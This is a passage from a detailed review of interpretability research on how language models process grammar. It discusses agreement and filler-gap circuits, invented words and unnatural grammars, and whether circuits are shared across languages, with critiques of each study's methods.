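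The Chinese evidence is weaker. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the agreement categories are the number and gender of pronouns and the match between nouns and classifiers (words that come between a numeral and a noun). Number agreement in pronouns overlaps heavily within its category (32%) but little with the other kinds (2%). Classifier-noun agreement overlaps less with other agreement (0.5%) than with non-agreement (2.1%). This fits separate mechanisms better than a general one for agreement, but it may also reflect how different the phenomena are, since the choice of classifier depends largely on the noun's meaning.

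Across pairs drawn from 90 languages, the overlap in units used for subject-verb agreement ranged from none, for Tamil and Breton, to 72%, for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. But languages with similar syntax are often related and may also have similar words and scripts, and this analysis didn't separate those similarities from grammar. Overlap also can't show whether the information is interchangeable between languages. Testing that requires interventions like those that *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) carried out in fifteen languages.

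### Grammatical category or surface similarity

Among the constructions compared so far, the filler-gap family has the best evidence for shared machinery. The important heads carry over between its constructions, and the form of the information does too, to a lesser degree. The swaps in pythia-1b provide similar evidence for agreement across different English sentence structures, but from only one model. The link between subject-verb agreement and other kinds of agreement is much less certain because it rests mostly on overlapping units. Constructions that linguists group under one name can also rely on different mechanisms, as negative polarity items do.

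Grammatical category seems to predict fairly well whether constructions share machinery at all. In one of Boguraev and colleagues' controls, "The boy that the man liked is" looks very much like the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked", but directions for gaps had little effect on the verb's number. They worked far better between clefts and questions, which look less alike. The comparison is imperfect because agreement also requires different output words, but the second control had the same outputs as several filler-gap constructions and also showed little transfer.

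Within a category, surface similarity better predicts how well a mechanism transfers. Changing "who" to "what" or using a different type of filler weakened the transfer of gaps. In pythia-1b's agreement circuit, adding "often" before the verb halved the circuit's control, although the grammatical relation stayed the same. A model could have a general mechanism and still use it most reliably in sentences that resemble the ones where it developed.

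Nobody has directly compared whether belonging to the same category or looking alike better predicts which constructions share machinery. Most constructions in the same category also share words and word order, so the two predictions usually agree. A fair test would compare pairs of sentences that look alike but contain different dependencies with pairs that look different but contain the same dependency, while keeping the output words the same throughout.

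## Whether circuits work on invented words and unnatural grammars

Researchers can separate grammar from familiar wording by using invented words. An English speaker who reads "a wug ungos the snorfle" can tell that "a wug" is the subject and is singular, without knowing what the invented words mean. A language model has no meanings for them either, and its training text almost certainly never put them together. If a circuit still works on such a sentence, it must be responding mostly to structure.

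Researchers call grammatical sentences with invented words jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020), which compared an LSTM's activity with human brain recordings, used them alongside ordinary sentences and word lists. Jabberwocky keeps the structure of a sentence but removes the meaning of its words, while a word list does the opposite. Yao and colleagues ran a weaker test on the pythia-1b circuit, using nouns and verbs that had played no part in the search for it but were all real words the model had learned well.

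### Rules that count words

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) combined invented words with unnatural grammars. It adapted a 2003 brain-imaging experiment in which German speakers judged sentences in Italian and Japanese, languages they didn't know. Some sentences followed natural rules and others followed rules based on counting words.

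A hierarchical rule refers to phrases, such as the subject, however long they are. A position-based rule refers to a word's place in the sequence, and linguists have argued that no human language could have such rules. The English versions were these:

| Kind | Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Plain statement | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
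| Hierarchical | Subordinate clause | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | … the woman reads chapter the |
| Hierarchical | Passive | a chapter is read by a woman | … is read by woman a |
| Position-based | "doesn't" as fifth word | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Position-based | Reversed word order | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |
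| Position-based | Question word second to last | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? |

The study also used three grammars of each kind in Italian and Japanese, for a total of 18, each with 1,106 pairs of sentences. The six models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short instruction, ten labelled examples (five "Yes" and five "No") and a test sentence. The researchers checked which of the two answers the model gave the higher probability.

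The table gives average accuracy over the three grammars and six models in each condition. Guessing would give 50%.

| Words | Hierarchical | Position-based |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 63% |
| Italian | 76% | 58% |
| Japanese | 76% | 70% |
| Invented | 66% | 57% |

The difference in Japanese wasn't statistically reliable. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, got 99% on two of the three Japanese position-based rules, so a model can sometimes apply such a rule very accurately after ten examples.

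### Which neurons the grammars share

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whether the models used different parts to handle the two kinds of grammar. They used attribution patching to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer, kept the top 1% of neurons for each grammar, and counted how many each pair of grammars shared. A "neuron" here is one entry of the vector that an attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream, whereas the neurons in the pythia-1b circuit are inside the MLP blocks.

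They compared the overlaps with a rank test, which counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from another. Dividing the reported statistic by the number of possible comparisons gives this frequency as a percentage, where 50% means no difference. Two hierarchical grammars shared more neurons than a mixed pair (one hierarchical, one position-based) in about 96% of comparisons for real words and 99% for invented words.

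These percentages call for some caution. The paper gives identical statistics for English, Italian and Japanese, and they are too large for the stated number of comparisons, so they probably come from one test on all three languages together. The group sizes also suggest that the tests included each grammar's overlap with itself, which is always complete. Removing those cases hardly changes the figures for hierarchical grammars (about 95% and 99%).

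After this correction, two position-based grammars shared more neurons than a mixed pair (one position-based, one hierarchical) in only about 44% of comparisons with real words and 50% with invented ones. They therefore had no more in common with each other than with the hierarchical grammars. They did overlap more when two languages used the same rule, such as reversed word order. The evidence supports one group of neurons that recurs across hierarchical grammars, but not a second group that handles position-based rules in general.

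### What selective damage adds

Overlap doesn't show that a model needs the shared neurons, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues disabled neurons by replacing their activity with its average, then repeated the Yes/No test. They pooled the neurons found for hierarchical grammars into one set and those found for position-based grammars into another. The second set was about twice as large because its grammars shared few neurons, so they trimmed it to the size of the first. A third set contained the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

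If the two kinds of grammar relied on separate mechanisms, disabling each set should mainly lower accuracy on its own kind. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain injuries. The table, again calculated from the paper's rank tests, shows how often disabling one set lowered accuracy more than disabling another.

| Test sentences | Hierarchical set worse than random | Position-based set worse than random | Hierarchical set worse than position-based set |
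|---|---|---|---|
| English, hierarchical | 100% | 76% | 90% |
| Italian, hierarchical | 95% | 76% | 80% |
| Japanese, hierarchical | 95% | 87% | 76% |
| English, position-based | 84% | 88% | 46% |
| Italian, position-based | 52% | 72% | 40% |
| Japanese, position-based | 92% | 87% | 69% |

The percentages measure how consistent the damage was, not how large. The experiment found only half of a double dissociation. The damage was selective on hierarchical sentences in every language, but on position-based sentences none of the differences between the two sets was statistically reliable, and in Japanese the hierarchical set did more damage, if anything.

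The result for hierarchical sentences is still informative. It compares two kinds of damage on the same sentences, so a difference in task difficulty can't explain it. The lack of a matching result for position-based grammars is more ambiguous. Accuracy on those grammars was often already close to 50%, which left little room for it to fall. But in English, disabling either set of neurons lowered accuracy more than disabling random neurons did, so the test could detect some effects. Perhaps both kinds of judgment depend on shared mechanisms for reading the examples and answering, and hierarchical sentences also depend on neurons of their own.

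Damage was selective in both Llama 3.1 models, Mistral and the larger Qwen, mainly in English and Italian, but in Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen, the two sets had similar effects on both kinds of grammar.

### From English to invented words

Hierarchical sentences are common in training data and position-based ones are rare, so neurons that simply respond to normal text could produce all of these results. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with invented words. "A woman reads a chapter" became a sentence like "a wug ungos the snorfle", with "a wug ungos snorfle the" as the ungrammatical version.

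The neurons for hierarchical English largely carried over to hierarchical invented sentences. In 97% of comparisons, they overlapped with the neurons for those sentences more than the position-based English neurons did. Disabling them also lowered accuracy on those sentences, more than disabling random neurons did in 97% of comparisons and more than disabling the position-based English neurons did in 79%. On position-based invented sentences, there was again no reliable difference between the effects of disabling the two English sets.

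This tests whether neurons found with real words are also necessary for sentences made of invented words, and they turned out to matter. It also goes beyond the agreement studies, which used single-token nouns, because tokenizers split most invented words into several tokens. It doesn't test whether the information is interchangeable.

The paper suggests that these mechanisms are more abstract than human ones, because the brain's language areas respond less to jabberwocky than to ordinary sentences. That contrast is doubtful, because these areas still respond to jabberwocky, and *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) cites several studies in which they were sensitive to its structure.

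### Could the last word be enough?

The researchers built ungrammatical sentences for the hierarchical grammars by swapping the last two words. In all the English examples, the ungrammatical version ends in "a" or "the", and the grammatical version never does. A model could therefore answer "No" whenever the last word is an article, without knowing what the subject is or where a phrase begins. The Italian examples have the same flaw, and the ungrammatical Japanese ones end in a particle where a verb should be.

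This could explain why the hierarchical grammars share so many neurons. The error is the same in all three constructions, and attribution patching finds neurons that respond to the difference between the two sentences in a pair. Neurons that detect misplaced articles would therefore score highly in all three. They would also respond to "a wug ungos snorfle the", because the invented sentences keep their real articles.

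The position-based grammars don't require counting either. The plain English examples all have five words, so the fifth position is always just before the final noun. Every English pair in the study differs only in the order of the last two words, and a rule about the last word would solve any of the six grammars. For reversed sentences, for example, the rule would be to answer "Yes" if the last word is an article.

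But the models averaged only 59–67% on the English position-based grammars, so they didn't learn whichever last-word rule fitted the ten examples. They did well when the right answer matched ordinary English and badly when it didn't. Similarly, one Italian rule requires the first article to match the gender of the last noun, so "No" was scored as correct for the normal Italian sentence "una donna legge un capitolo". Accuracy on this rule ranged from 38% to 51%. The prompt asked "Is this sentence grammatical?", so "Yes" was arguably the right answer for that sentence.

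The conflict with ordinary English could also make one mechanism look like two. For example, a neuron might be active when a sentence ends in an article and make "No" more likely. That helps on "a woman reads chapter a", where "No" is right, but hurts on "chapter a reads woman a", where the right answer is "Yes" because the sentence follows the reversal rule. The paper appears to rank neurons by how much more likely they make the right answer. If so, the search would select this neuron for hierarchical grammars and leave it out for reversed ones, although it does the same thing in both.

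This can't be the full explanation, because disabling such a neuron should then improve accuracy on reversed sentences. In English, disabling the hierarchical set lowered accuracy on position-based grammars more than disabling random neurons did. But that result pools reversal with two other rules, so it might hide an improvement on reversal alone.

Better test items would contain errors that a model can't detect from two neighbouring words alone. In "The wugs near the snorfle is old", the words "snorfle is" fit together, so the model can detect the error only by connecting the verb to "wugs". An unnatural grammar could instead make the verb agree with the nearest noun. Both grammars would use the same words in the same order and differ only in which noun controls the verb.

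### Answering "Yes" and predicting the next word

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b works while the model predicts a verb, whereas the neurons in this experiment work while a model answers a question about a sentence, which may be a different skill. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that we can read grammaticality from the probabilities of models trained only to predict text, yet these models seem unable to judge grammaticality explicitly. Hanna and Mueller found a similar gap for ambiguous sentences, where the features that guided prediction barely overlapped with those that guided answers to questions.

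A neuron in the hierarchical set might detect a misplaced article, help compare the test sentence with the labelled examples, or help turn that comparison into a "No". Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the task may make models more sensitive to valid structure, and that they didn't test the neurons on anything else. They also treat the neurons as an unordered set, so we don't know what any of them does or how they are connected.

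The contrast may be weaker in ordinary prediction. In a 2024 workshop version of the study, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. Surprisal on hierarchical grammars was lower than or comparable to surprisal on position-based ones. They could settle the matter by disabling the same neurons and checking whether the model still gives "chapter the" a lower probability than "the chapter".

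### What invented words still give away

Invented words remove fewer clues to structure than they seem to. In "the gunzle is snugoed by the wugen", the real words "the", "is" and "by", together with the ending "-ed", are enough to identify a passive. In "Gomu herdles that the blincos…", the capital letter marks a name, "-s" suggests a verb, and "that" introduces a clause. These clues are reliable, but they are also among the most frequent word patterns in English, so a model that had learned only which endings and small words tend to occur together would do fairly well on such sentences.

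Structure and familiarity are hard to separate because English marks structure with function words and endings, but we can at least vary the content words more strictly. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes shuffling the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of web text. Each word may replace only a word with the same detailed grammatical label, so a plural noun replaces another plural noun and agreement is preserved. "The keys to the cabinet are old" might become "The rivers to the opinion are loud". Every word is still in the model's training data and the tokenizer splits it as usual, but the combinations no longer make sense. This method would suit the pythia-1b circuit, since single-token nouns could replace one another.

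### Later evidence

No later study seems to have disabled neurons found with real words and then tested the model on invented ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the most similar method, on 67 grammatical phenomena, but they left out the nonsense sentences from one of their agreement benchmarks. They scored models by sentence probability instead of Yes/No answers, which avoids one of the problems above.

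They found no units for syntax in general, which fits poorly with the idea of a general set of neurons for hierarchical structure. A plausible reason for the difference is that their ungrammatical sentences contain many kinds of error, while the three hierarchical English grammars contain only one. They also describe earlier work that located language-selective units by comparing sentences with lists of non-words. Disabling those units harmed language performance more than disabling other units did. But the non-word lists lack both meaning and structure, so it's unclear from this comparison which of the two the units respond to.

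*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) varied sentence structure and word meaning separately, but without intervening on any model. It measured how similarly different models represent the same inputs. Natural sentences gave the highest similarity, followed by word lists (0.38), jabberwocky (0.34) and lists of non-words (0.31). Adding sentence structure to non-words thus raised similarity only slightly. This doesn't rule out a shared circuit, because a few components could handle structure while most of the activity depends on the words.

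Work on unnatural grammars has mostly asked what models can learn, not which of their parts they use. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English and found that the models learned natural English more easily. In one altered language, a marker for the verb's number appears several words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* (Hunter, 2025) objects that the most important comparison is confounded. The control language puts the marker directly after the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf"), so the two languages differ in the marker's distance from the verb as well as in whether the rule counts words. The control also doesn't test a rule based on phrases.

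Other studies cast doubt on whether models separate natural from unnatural languages at all. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested many more alterations and languages and found that GPT-2 didn't reliably learn the natural ones more easily. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the probabilities that models give to sentences.

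Scale may weaken the preference further. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models learn unnatural languages better and become less sensitive to structural features, provided the text keeps its meaning. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, by contrast, found larger accuracy gaps between the two kinds of grammar in larger models, and suggested that specialisation grows with scale. The two findings can both be true, because training gives a model far more evidence for an unnatural rule than ten examples in a prompt do. The neurons a model uses for hierarchical sentences may therefore reflect the text it learned from, and a model trained on position-based grammars might develop equally consistent neurons for those.

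## Whether languages share circuits for the same grammar

Sentences with invented words keep English articles and endings, but translation replaces those too. "Las llaves del armario están" shares no words with "The keys to the cabinet are", but its verb still has to match a plural subject. A model trained on both languages could use one circuit for both sentences, or it could have learned a separate agreement circuit for each language.

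### One head for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, searched for the agreement circuit in Gemma 2B, an open Google model, once with English sentences and once with Spanish ones. In English, the subject might be "executive", which needs "has", or "executives", which needs "have", with a relative clause before the verb. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect, head 4 in layer 17 also helped, and head 7 in layer 17 favoured the wrong form. The same three heads mattered in Spanish, each in the same direction. (The main agreement head in pythia-1b is also head 7 in layer 13, but that is a coincidence, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary.)

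One neuron in the MLP block of layer 13 responds to the head's signal. It takes positive values after plural subjects, raising the scores of forms like "are" and "were", and negative values after singular subjects, raising "is" and "has". It has the same effect on the Spanish forms. The circuits aren't identical, however, because a later MLP block contributes more in Spanish.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also tested whether the number signal from English works in Spanish. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the main head's outputs on English sentences. This direction separated singular from plural subjects. Adding a multiple of it to the head's output on a Spanish sentence with a singular subject made the model prefer the plural verb, and subtracting it when the subject was plural made the model prefer the singular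 verb. The other top predictions mostly stayed the same. The analysis doesn't choose the direction for its effect on verbs, so the result is less open to the objection that a trained direction can force outputs, although the researchers did tune the size of the multiple.

Two other Gemma models also had one main head for both languages. In one, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the model's preference between Spanish verb forms when the subject was plural, but only weakened it when the subject was singular. The study covers two related European languages and one family of models, so it shows that languages can share circuits but not how common this is.

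### Where English and Chinese differ

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a less similar pair of languages, English and Chinese. They asked whether a model uses the same circuit when both languages handle a grammatical task in the same way, and different circuits when they handle it differently.

For the first question, they used the task with John, Mary and the drink, which works the same way in Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, they counted how often each attention head made a sizeable contribution. The counts for English and Chinese correlated at 0.72. The counts for this task and an unrelated one, both in English, correlated at 0.48, so much of the similarity probably comes from heads the model uses for many purposes. Patching gave better evidence of a shared circuit. Most of the important heads were the same in both languages and had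 the same roles, such as detecting the repeated name.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two models, one trained on English and one on Chinese, and found circuits with largely the same roles. Similar circuits can therefore develop in models that learn the languages separately. So a multilingual model that performs the same steps in two languages may still have learned them separately for each. Shared components are better evidence that it learned the steps once, though Franco and colleagues later found on this task that even shared heads can receive different signals.

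For the second question, they used prompts like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which needs "walked". The Chinese verb has the same form in both clauses. In Qwen2-0.5B, three heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. Disabling them lowered the right verb by an average of 142 places in the ranking of possible next tokens in English, and by 202 in Chinese. Two other heads promote past-tense forms, and at least one of them was often active in English but not in Chinese. When the last few MLP blocks were disabled, the share of English prompts on which the right verb ranked first fell from 58% to 18%. The Chinese share fell from 26% to 24%, a difference of one verb out of 62.

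This is consistent with a shared circuit that has extra parts for English verb endings. But the Chinese version of the task requires only copying, so it doesn't need parts that change a verb's ending. A comparison across many languages that change the verb would be more informative.

### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, from August 2026, makes that comparison for present-tense agreement. It covers 24 languages that mark person or number on the verb, four that don't (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English, which marks only the third person singular on most verbs. It tests six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen).

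Every prompt is a version of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into the language under test. The model should continue with "speaks". The prompts are paired so that the two differ only in the pronoun. The researchers patched one attention head at a time from one prompt into the other and measured the effect in two ways.

Let $y_{\text{clean}}$ be the verb ending that fits the prompt supplying the activity, $y_{\text{corr}}$ the ending that fits the prompt receiving it, and $L(y)$ the model's score for an ending. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the score of the first ending:

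$$M_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{patch}}(y_{\text{clean}}) - L_{\text{corr}}(y_{\text{clean}})$$

Minimal-pair recovery uses the gap between the two endings, $\Delta = L(y_{\text{clean}}) - L(y_{\text{corr}})$, and gives the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch restores:

$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}$$

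The Spanish verb "meter" ("to put") becomes "meto" after "yo" ("I") and "metes" after "tú" ("you"). The tokenizer splits both forms after "met", so the model has to predict either "o" or "es" as the next token.

| Run (invented numbers) | Score of "o" | Score of "es" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yo", no intervention | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| "Tú", no intervention | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| "Tú", head A's output from "yo" | 8 | 10 | −2 |
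| "Tú", head B's output from "yo" | 8 | 13 | −5 |

Both heads have a target-logit recovery of 2, because both raise "o" from 6 to 8. Head A's minimal-pair recovery is (−2 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 30%. Head B's is zero, because it raises both endings equally and so doesn't help the model choose between them. Minimal-pair recovery is the better measure of agreement, but it doesn't work for Swedish, where "jag talar" ("I speak") and "du talar" ("you speak") have the same verb form, so there is no gap to restore.

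To compare two languages, the researchers correlated the heads' absolute effects in one language with those in the other. The table gives the average minimal-pair results for languages that inflect their verbs.

| Contrast | Spanish example | Does "speak" change in English? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" and "you" | hablo, hablas | No | 0.66 |
| "I" and "he" | hablo, habla | Yes | 0.62 |
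| "He" and "they" | habla, hablan | Yes | 0.55 |
| "We" and "they" | hablamos, hablan | No | 0.51 |

The overall average similarity was 0.59, with a large standard deviation of 0.32. Closely related languages alone don't account for the result, since similarities were positive across most pairs. In BLOOM, similarity tended to increase during training. Further training to follow instructions made no consistent difference in any family.

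Target-logit recovery can be measured for all 29 languages. Inflecting languages were less similar to one another on this measure than on the other, but in every model family they were still more similar to one another than to languages without inflection. The four languages without inflection had fairly low similarity to one another.

### English as a bridge case

English can behave like either group, because two of the four contrasts change the English verb and two don't. In all six models, English was more similar to the inflecting languages on the contrasts that change its verb than on the two that don't. The amount of English in the training data can't explain this, since it's the same for every contrast. The choice of contrasts probably doesn't explain it either, because among the inflecting languages, the average minimal-pair similarity is 0.59 for both pairs of contrasts.

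The paper concludes that models share circuits when languages require the same grammatical operation. That may be right, but noise could produce a similar pattern. In a language where the verb doesn't change with the pronoun, patching has little to restore, so the measured effects of individual heads may be mostly random. Such effects would correlate weakly between languages even if the model used the same heads in both. This would also explain why the results for languages without inflection weren't very similar to one another. Comparing two sets of prompts in the same language would show how much of the difference between languages is noise.

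The two kinds of English prompt also involve different tasks. After "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: I", the model can copy the right answer from the prompt. When the prompt ends in "he" instead, the model has to change the verb. The English result may therefore reflect a real difference between circuits for copying and for inflecting, which is weaker evidence about agreement.

### What conjugation prompts leave out

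Naming the task probably helps the model draw on conjugation tables from its training text, and the model may not use the same heads in an ordinary sentence. The subject is also always a pronoun right next to the verb, with no distractor, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun or pronoun would do just as well. GPT-2 and the earlier LSTM used a separate mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs, so heads found this way may not be the ones that handle "The keys to the cabinet are".

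The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the final token. "Meto" and "metes" pass this filter, but "conozco" and "conoces" ("I know" and "you know") don't, because the tokenizer splits them into "con-oz-co" and "con-oces". They also dropped prompts that the model got wrong. Both steps make patching easier to interpret, but they favour regular, well-learned verbs, for which languages may be most alike.

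The similarity score compares only the locations of the important heads, so a head that favours the right ending in Spanish and the wrong one in Russian counts as equally important in both. The study also leaves out MLP blocks, which contribute substantially to the choice of verb form in Gemma 2B and pythia-1b.

As evidence that the shared heads have the same role, the paper reports how they divide their attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. These profiles had a similarity of about 0.93 between languages, but this measure can't distinguish roles very well. In inflecting languages, important heads put on average 29% of their attention on the pronoun, 2% on the infinitive and 69% elsewhere, compared with 18%, 6% and 76% in the others. The paper treats these two profiles as clearly different, yet their correlation is 0.97.

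Swapping activity between languages would be a stronger test. We could take a head's output after "ellos" ("they") in a Spanish prompt and insert it after "он" ("he") in a Russian one. If the model then chose the Russian plural ending, the head's signal would mean the same thing in both languages. If the ending didn't change, or the model switched to a Spanish ending, the signal would be at least partly specific to Spanish.

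### One direction, many languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, also from August 2026, comes closer to such a test. It uses ordinary sentences with three constructions in fifteen languages, though not every language has a suitable form of all three.

| Construction | English example | Continuations | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
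| Number agreement | "The man / men near the cabinet" | "is" / "are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because" | "he" / "she" | 13 |
| Filler-gap dependency | "I know that / what she saw" | "the" / "." | 7 |

The four models have 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Two of them, mGPT and tiny-aya-base, come from explicitly multilingual projects, and the other two are small Llama models. The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction in the residual stream from sentences in one language, such as Italian. They then used it to swap grammatical number between two sentences in another language, such as Bulgarian.

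Directions from other languages changed predictions reliably more than two kinds of control did, for all three constructions and in all four models. One control applied a direction to a different construction. The other measured the direction's effect on unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". Agreement directions also worked with verbs they hadn't been trained on, such as "has" and "have". For filler-gap dependencies, the effect on new continuations was mostly not reliably larger than the effect on unrelated words.

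Both sentences in each swap are in the language under test, and only the direction comes from another language. The swap would therefore work even if "plural" were at one end of the direction in Italian and at the opposite end in Bulgarian. Success shows that the two languages represent number along the same line, but not that an Italian plural would act as a plural in Bulgarian. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did test whether one language's plural acts as a plural in another, and found that pushing in the English plural direction produced Spanish plurals.

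The sentences are also close translations of one another, so a direction might separate the words for "man" from the words for "men" without representing number in general. The researchers argue against this because agreement directions worked with new verbs, but that test used the same nouns. Kumon and Yanaka found that learned directions in the residual stream of Pythia 1B failed when all the words were new. For pronoun gender, the shared information may have little to do with grammar, because it could simply be that Mary is a woman.

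### Word order, family or training data

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The researchers measured the distance between languages with a standard database of syntactic features, including word order. For each standard deviation of extra distance, the effect of a swap fell by 0.32 to 1.04 in log-odds (a 27–65% reduction in odds), depending on the construction and the position in the sentence. These figures could overstate the effect of distance if they include swaps within a single language, which have zero distance and high scores. Kryvosheieva and colleagues likewise found, across 57 languages, that those with similar syntax share more units for agreement.

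Language family explained less of the pattern of transfer. The researchers grouped languages by how transfer occurred between them and scored how well the groups matched language families, on a scale from −1 to 1 (a perfect match). For the two kinds of agreement, no score was above 0.24 and more than half were negative. The match was somewhat better for filler-gap dependencies, but that comparison included only seven languages.

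We can't tell whether word order itself matters. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share tokens and related words, and the researchers had too few languages to separate these factors. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages written in different scripts. (Comparing one language in two scripts is a cleaner way to isolate the effect of writing.)

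To test the effect of training data, the researchers used mGPT, the only one of the four models whose training data is public. They gave each language a "hub" score for how well directions transferred to and from it, then correlated the scores with two factors that might explain them.

| Correlation of hub score with | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
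| Amount of training data | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The paper concludes that typical languages are hubs and that the amount of data matters little. That fits two of the constructions, but the correlation for pronoun gender is strong, at 0.72. The sample also determines which languages count as typical. Most of the sampled languages are European, so a typical European language has many close neighbours in the study, while a typical Asian language has few. The researchers call the correlations suggestive because there are only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

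### Shared features for number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for smaller units of meaning. Like Hanna and Mueller in their work on garden-path sentences, they used sparse autoencoders, which they trained on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama 3's training text is English, while Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages.

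For each language and grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, they also trained a probe to detect the property from the model's activity. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For a given property, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

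When the researchers disabled every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' performance in Llama 3 fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Disabling only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. So the probes depend mostly on a fairly small set of features common to many languages.

To test whether such features also affect what the model writes, Brinkmann and colleagues changed single features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They could often change a translation's tense, number or gender, usually without disturbing the other two. But changing one feature wasn't always enough, and they often had to set features to values outside the normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on the probes also had little effect on the model's output.

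The autoencoders may exaggerate the sharing, because they were trained mainly on English text. A feature specific to Turkish would rarely have been active during that training, so the autoencoders were unlikely to learn to represent it separately. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct activity from other languages, but good reconstruction doesn't rule out missing features.

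### A general rule or the dominant language

Languages could share circuits because the model has learned a rule that applies across languages, or because it processes other languages with circuits that developed for English. Most of the models in these studies learned from far more English than any other language.

Some of the results are hard to explain by English alone. In the study of 29 languages, the contrast between "I" and "you" had the highest similarity. Regular English verbs don't mark that contrast, so the similarity couldn't have come from a circuit for English verb endings, although English might still have taught the model to keep track of pronouns. Brinkmann and colleagues also found about as much overlap in Aya as in Llama 3, despite their different training data.

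Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English text from 20% to 90%. They also trained one model on the other four languages alone. In all of their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were active across languages, while features in the first and last layers were more specific to one language. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, so sharing doesn't require English or any other dominant language.

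The training mix still affected what the models shared across languages. As the proportion of English rose, the overlap between other languages' specific features and English ones increased from 77% to 84%. So a shared representation can exist without English but become more like English when English dominates the training data. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly expect the shared concepts in Llama 3 to reflect how English handles them.

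A dominant language could also matter because of its grammar rather than its share of the data. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained 16 small models, each on English and one other language, and controlled how much of each language the models saw and in what order. They tested structural priming, in which a sentence becomes more probable after another sentence with the same structure. For example, a Dutch sentence built like "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" should make an English sentence with that structure more probable relative to one built like "The cook shows the boxer a hat".

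Priming worked across languages, but more reliably from the other language into English than the reverse, even when the model learned English second and English made up only a quarter of the training text. Arnett and colleagues suggest that priming affects English sentences more because English relies heavily on word order. Some English in the supposedly non-English data could also have contributed. Priming was weaker between English and Polish or Greek, which have freer word order, than between English and Dutch or Spanish.

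These last two studies show that some sharing doesn't depend on English being dominant, but neither traced an agreement circuit. Priming measures only the model's output, and Harrasse and colleagues looked at features of all kinds, of which grammar is a small part. Harrasse and colleagues have released their models, including the one trained without English. German, French and Arabic verbs all agree with their subjects, so researchers could look for a shared agreement head in that model.

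## Whether circuits survive a change of script or notation

Serbian speakers write in two alphabets. "Ključevi od ormara su" and "Кључеви од ормара су" are the same words in the same order, meaning "the keys to the cabinet are". Switching alphabets changes only the letters, while translation replaces the vocabulary and often the grammar, so a general circuit should survive a switch of alphabet more easily than a translation. The same applies to a change of notation, such as writing "2 × 12 + 3" as "two times twelve plus three".

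### One word in two scripts

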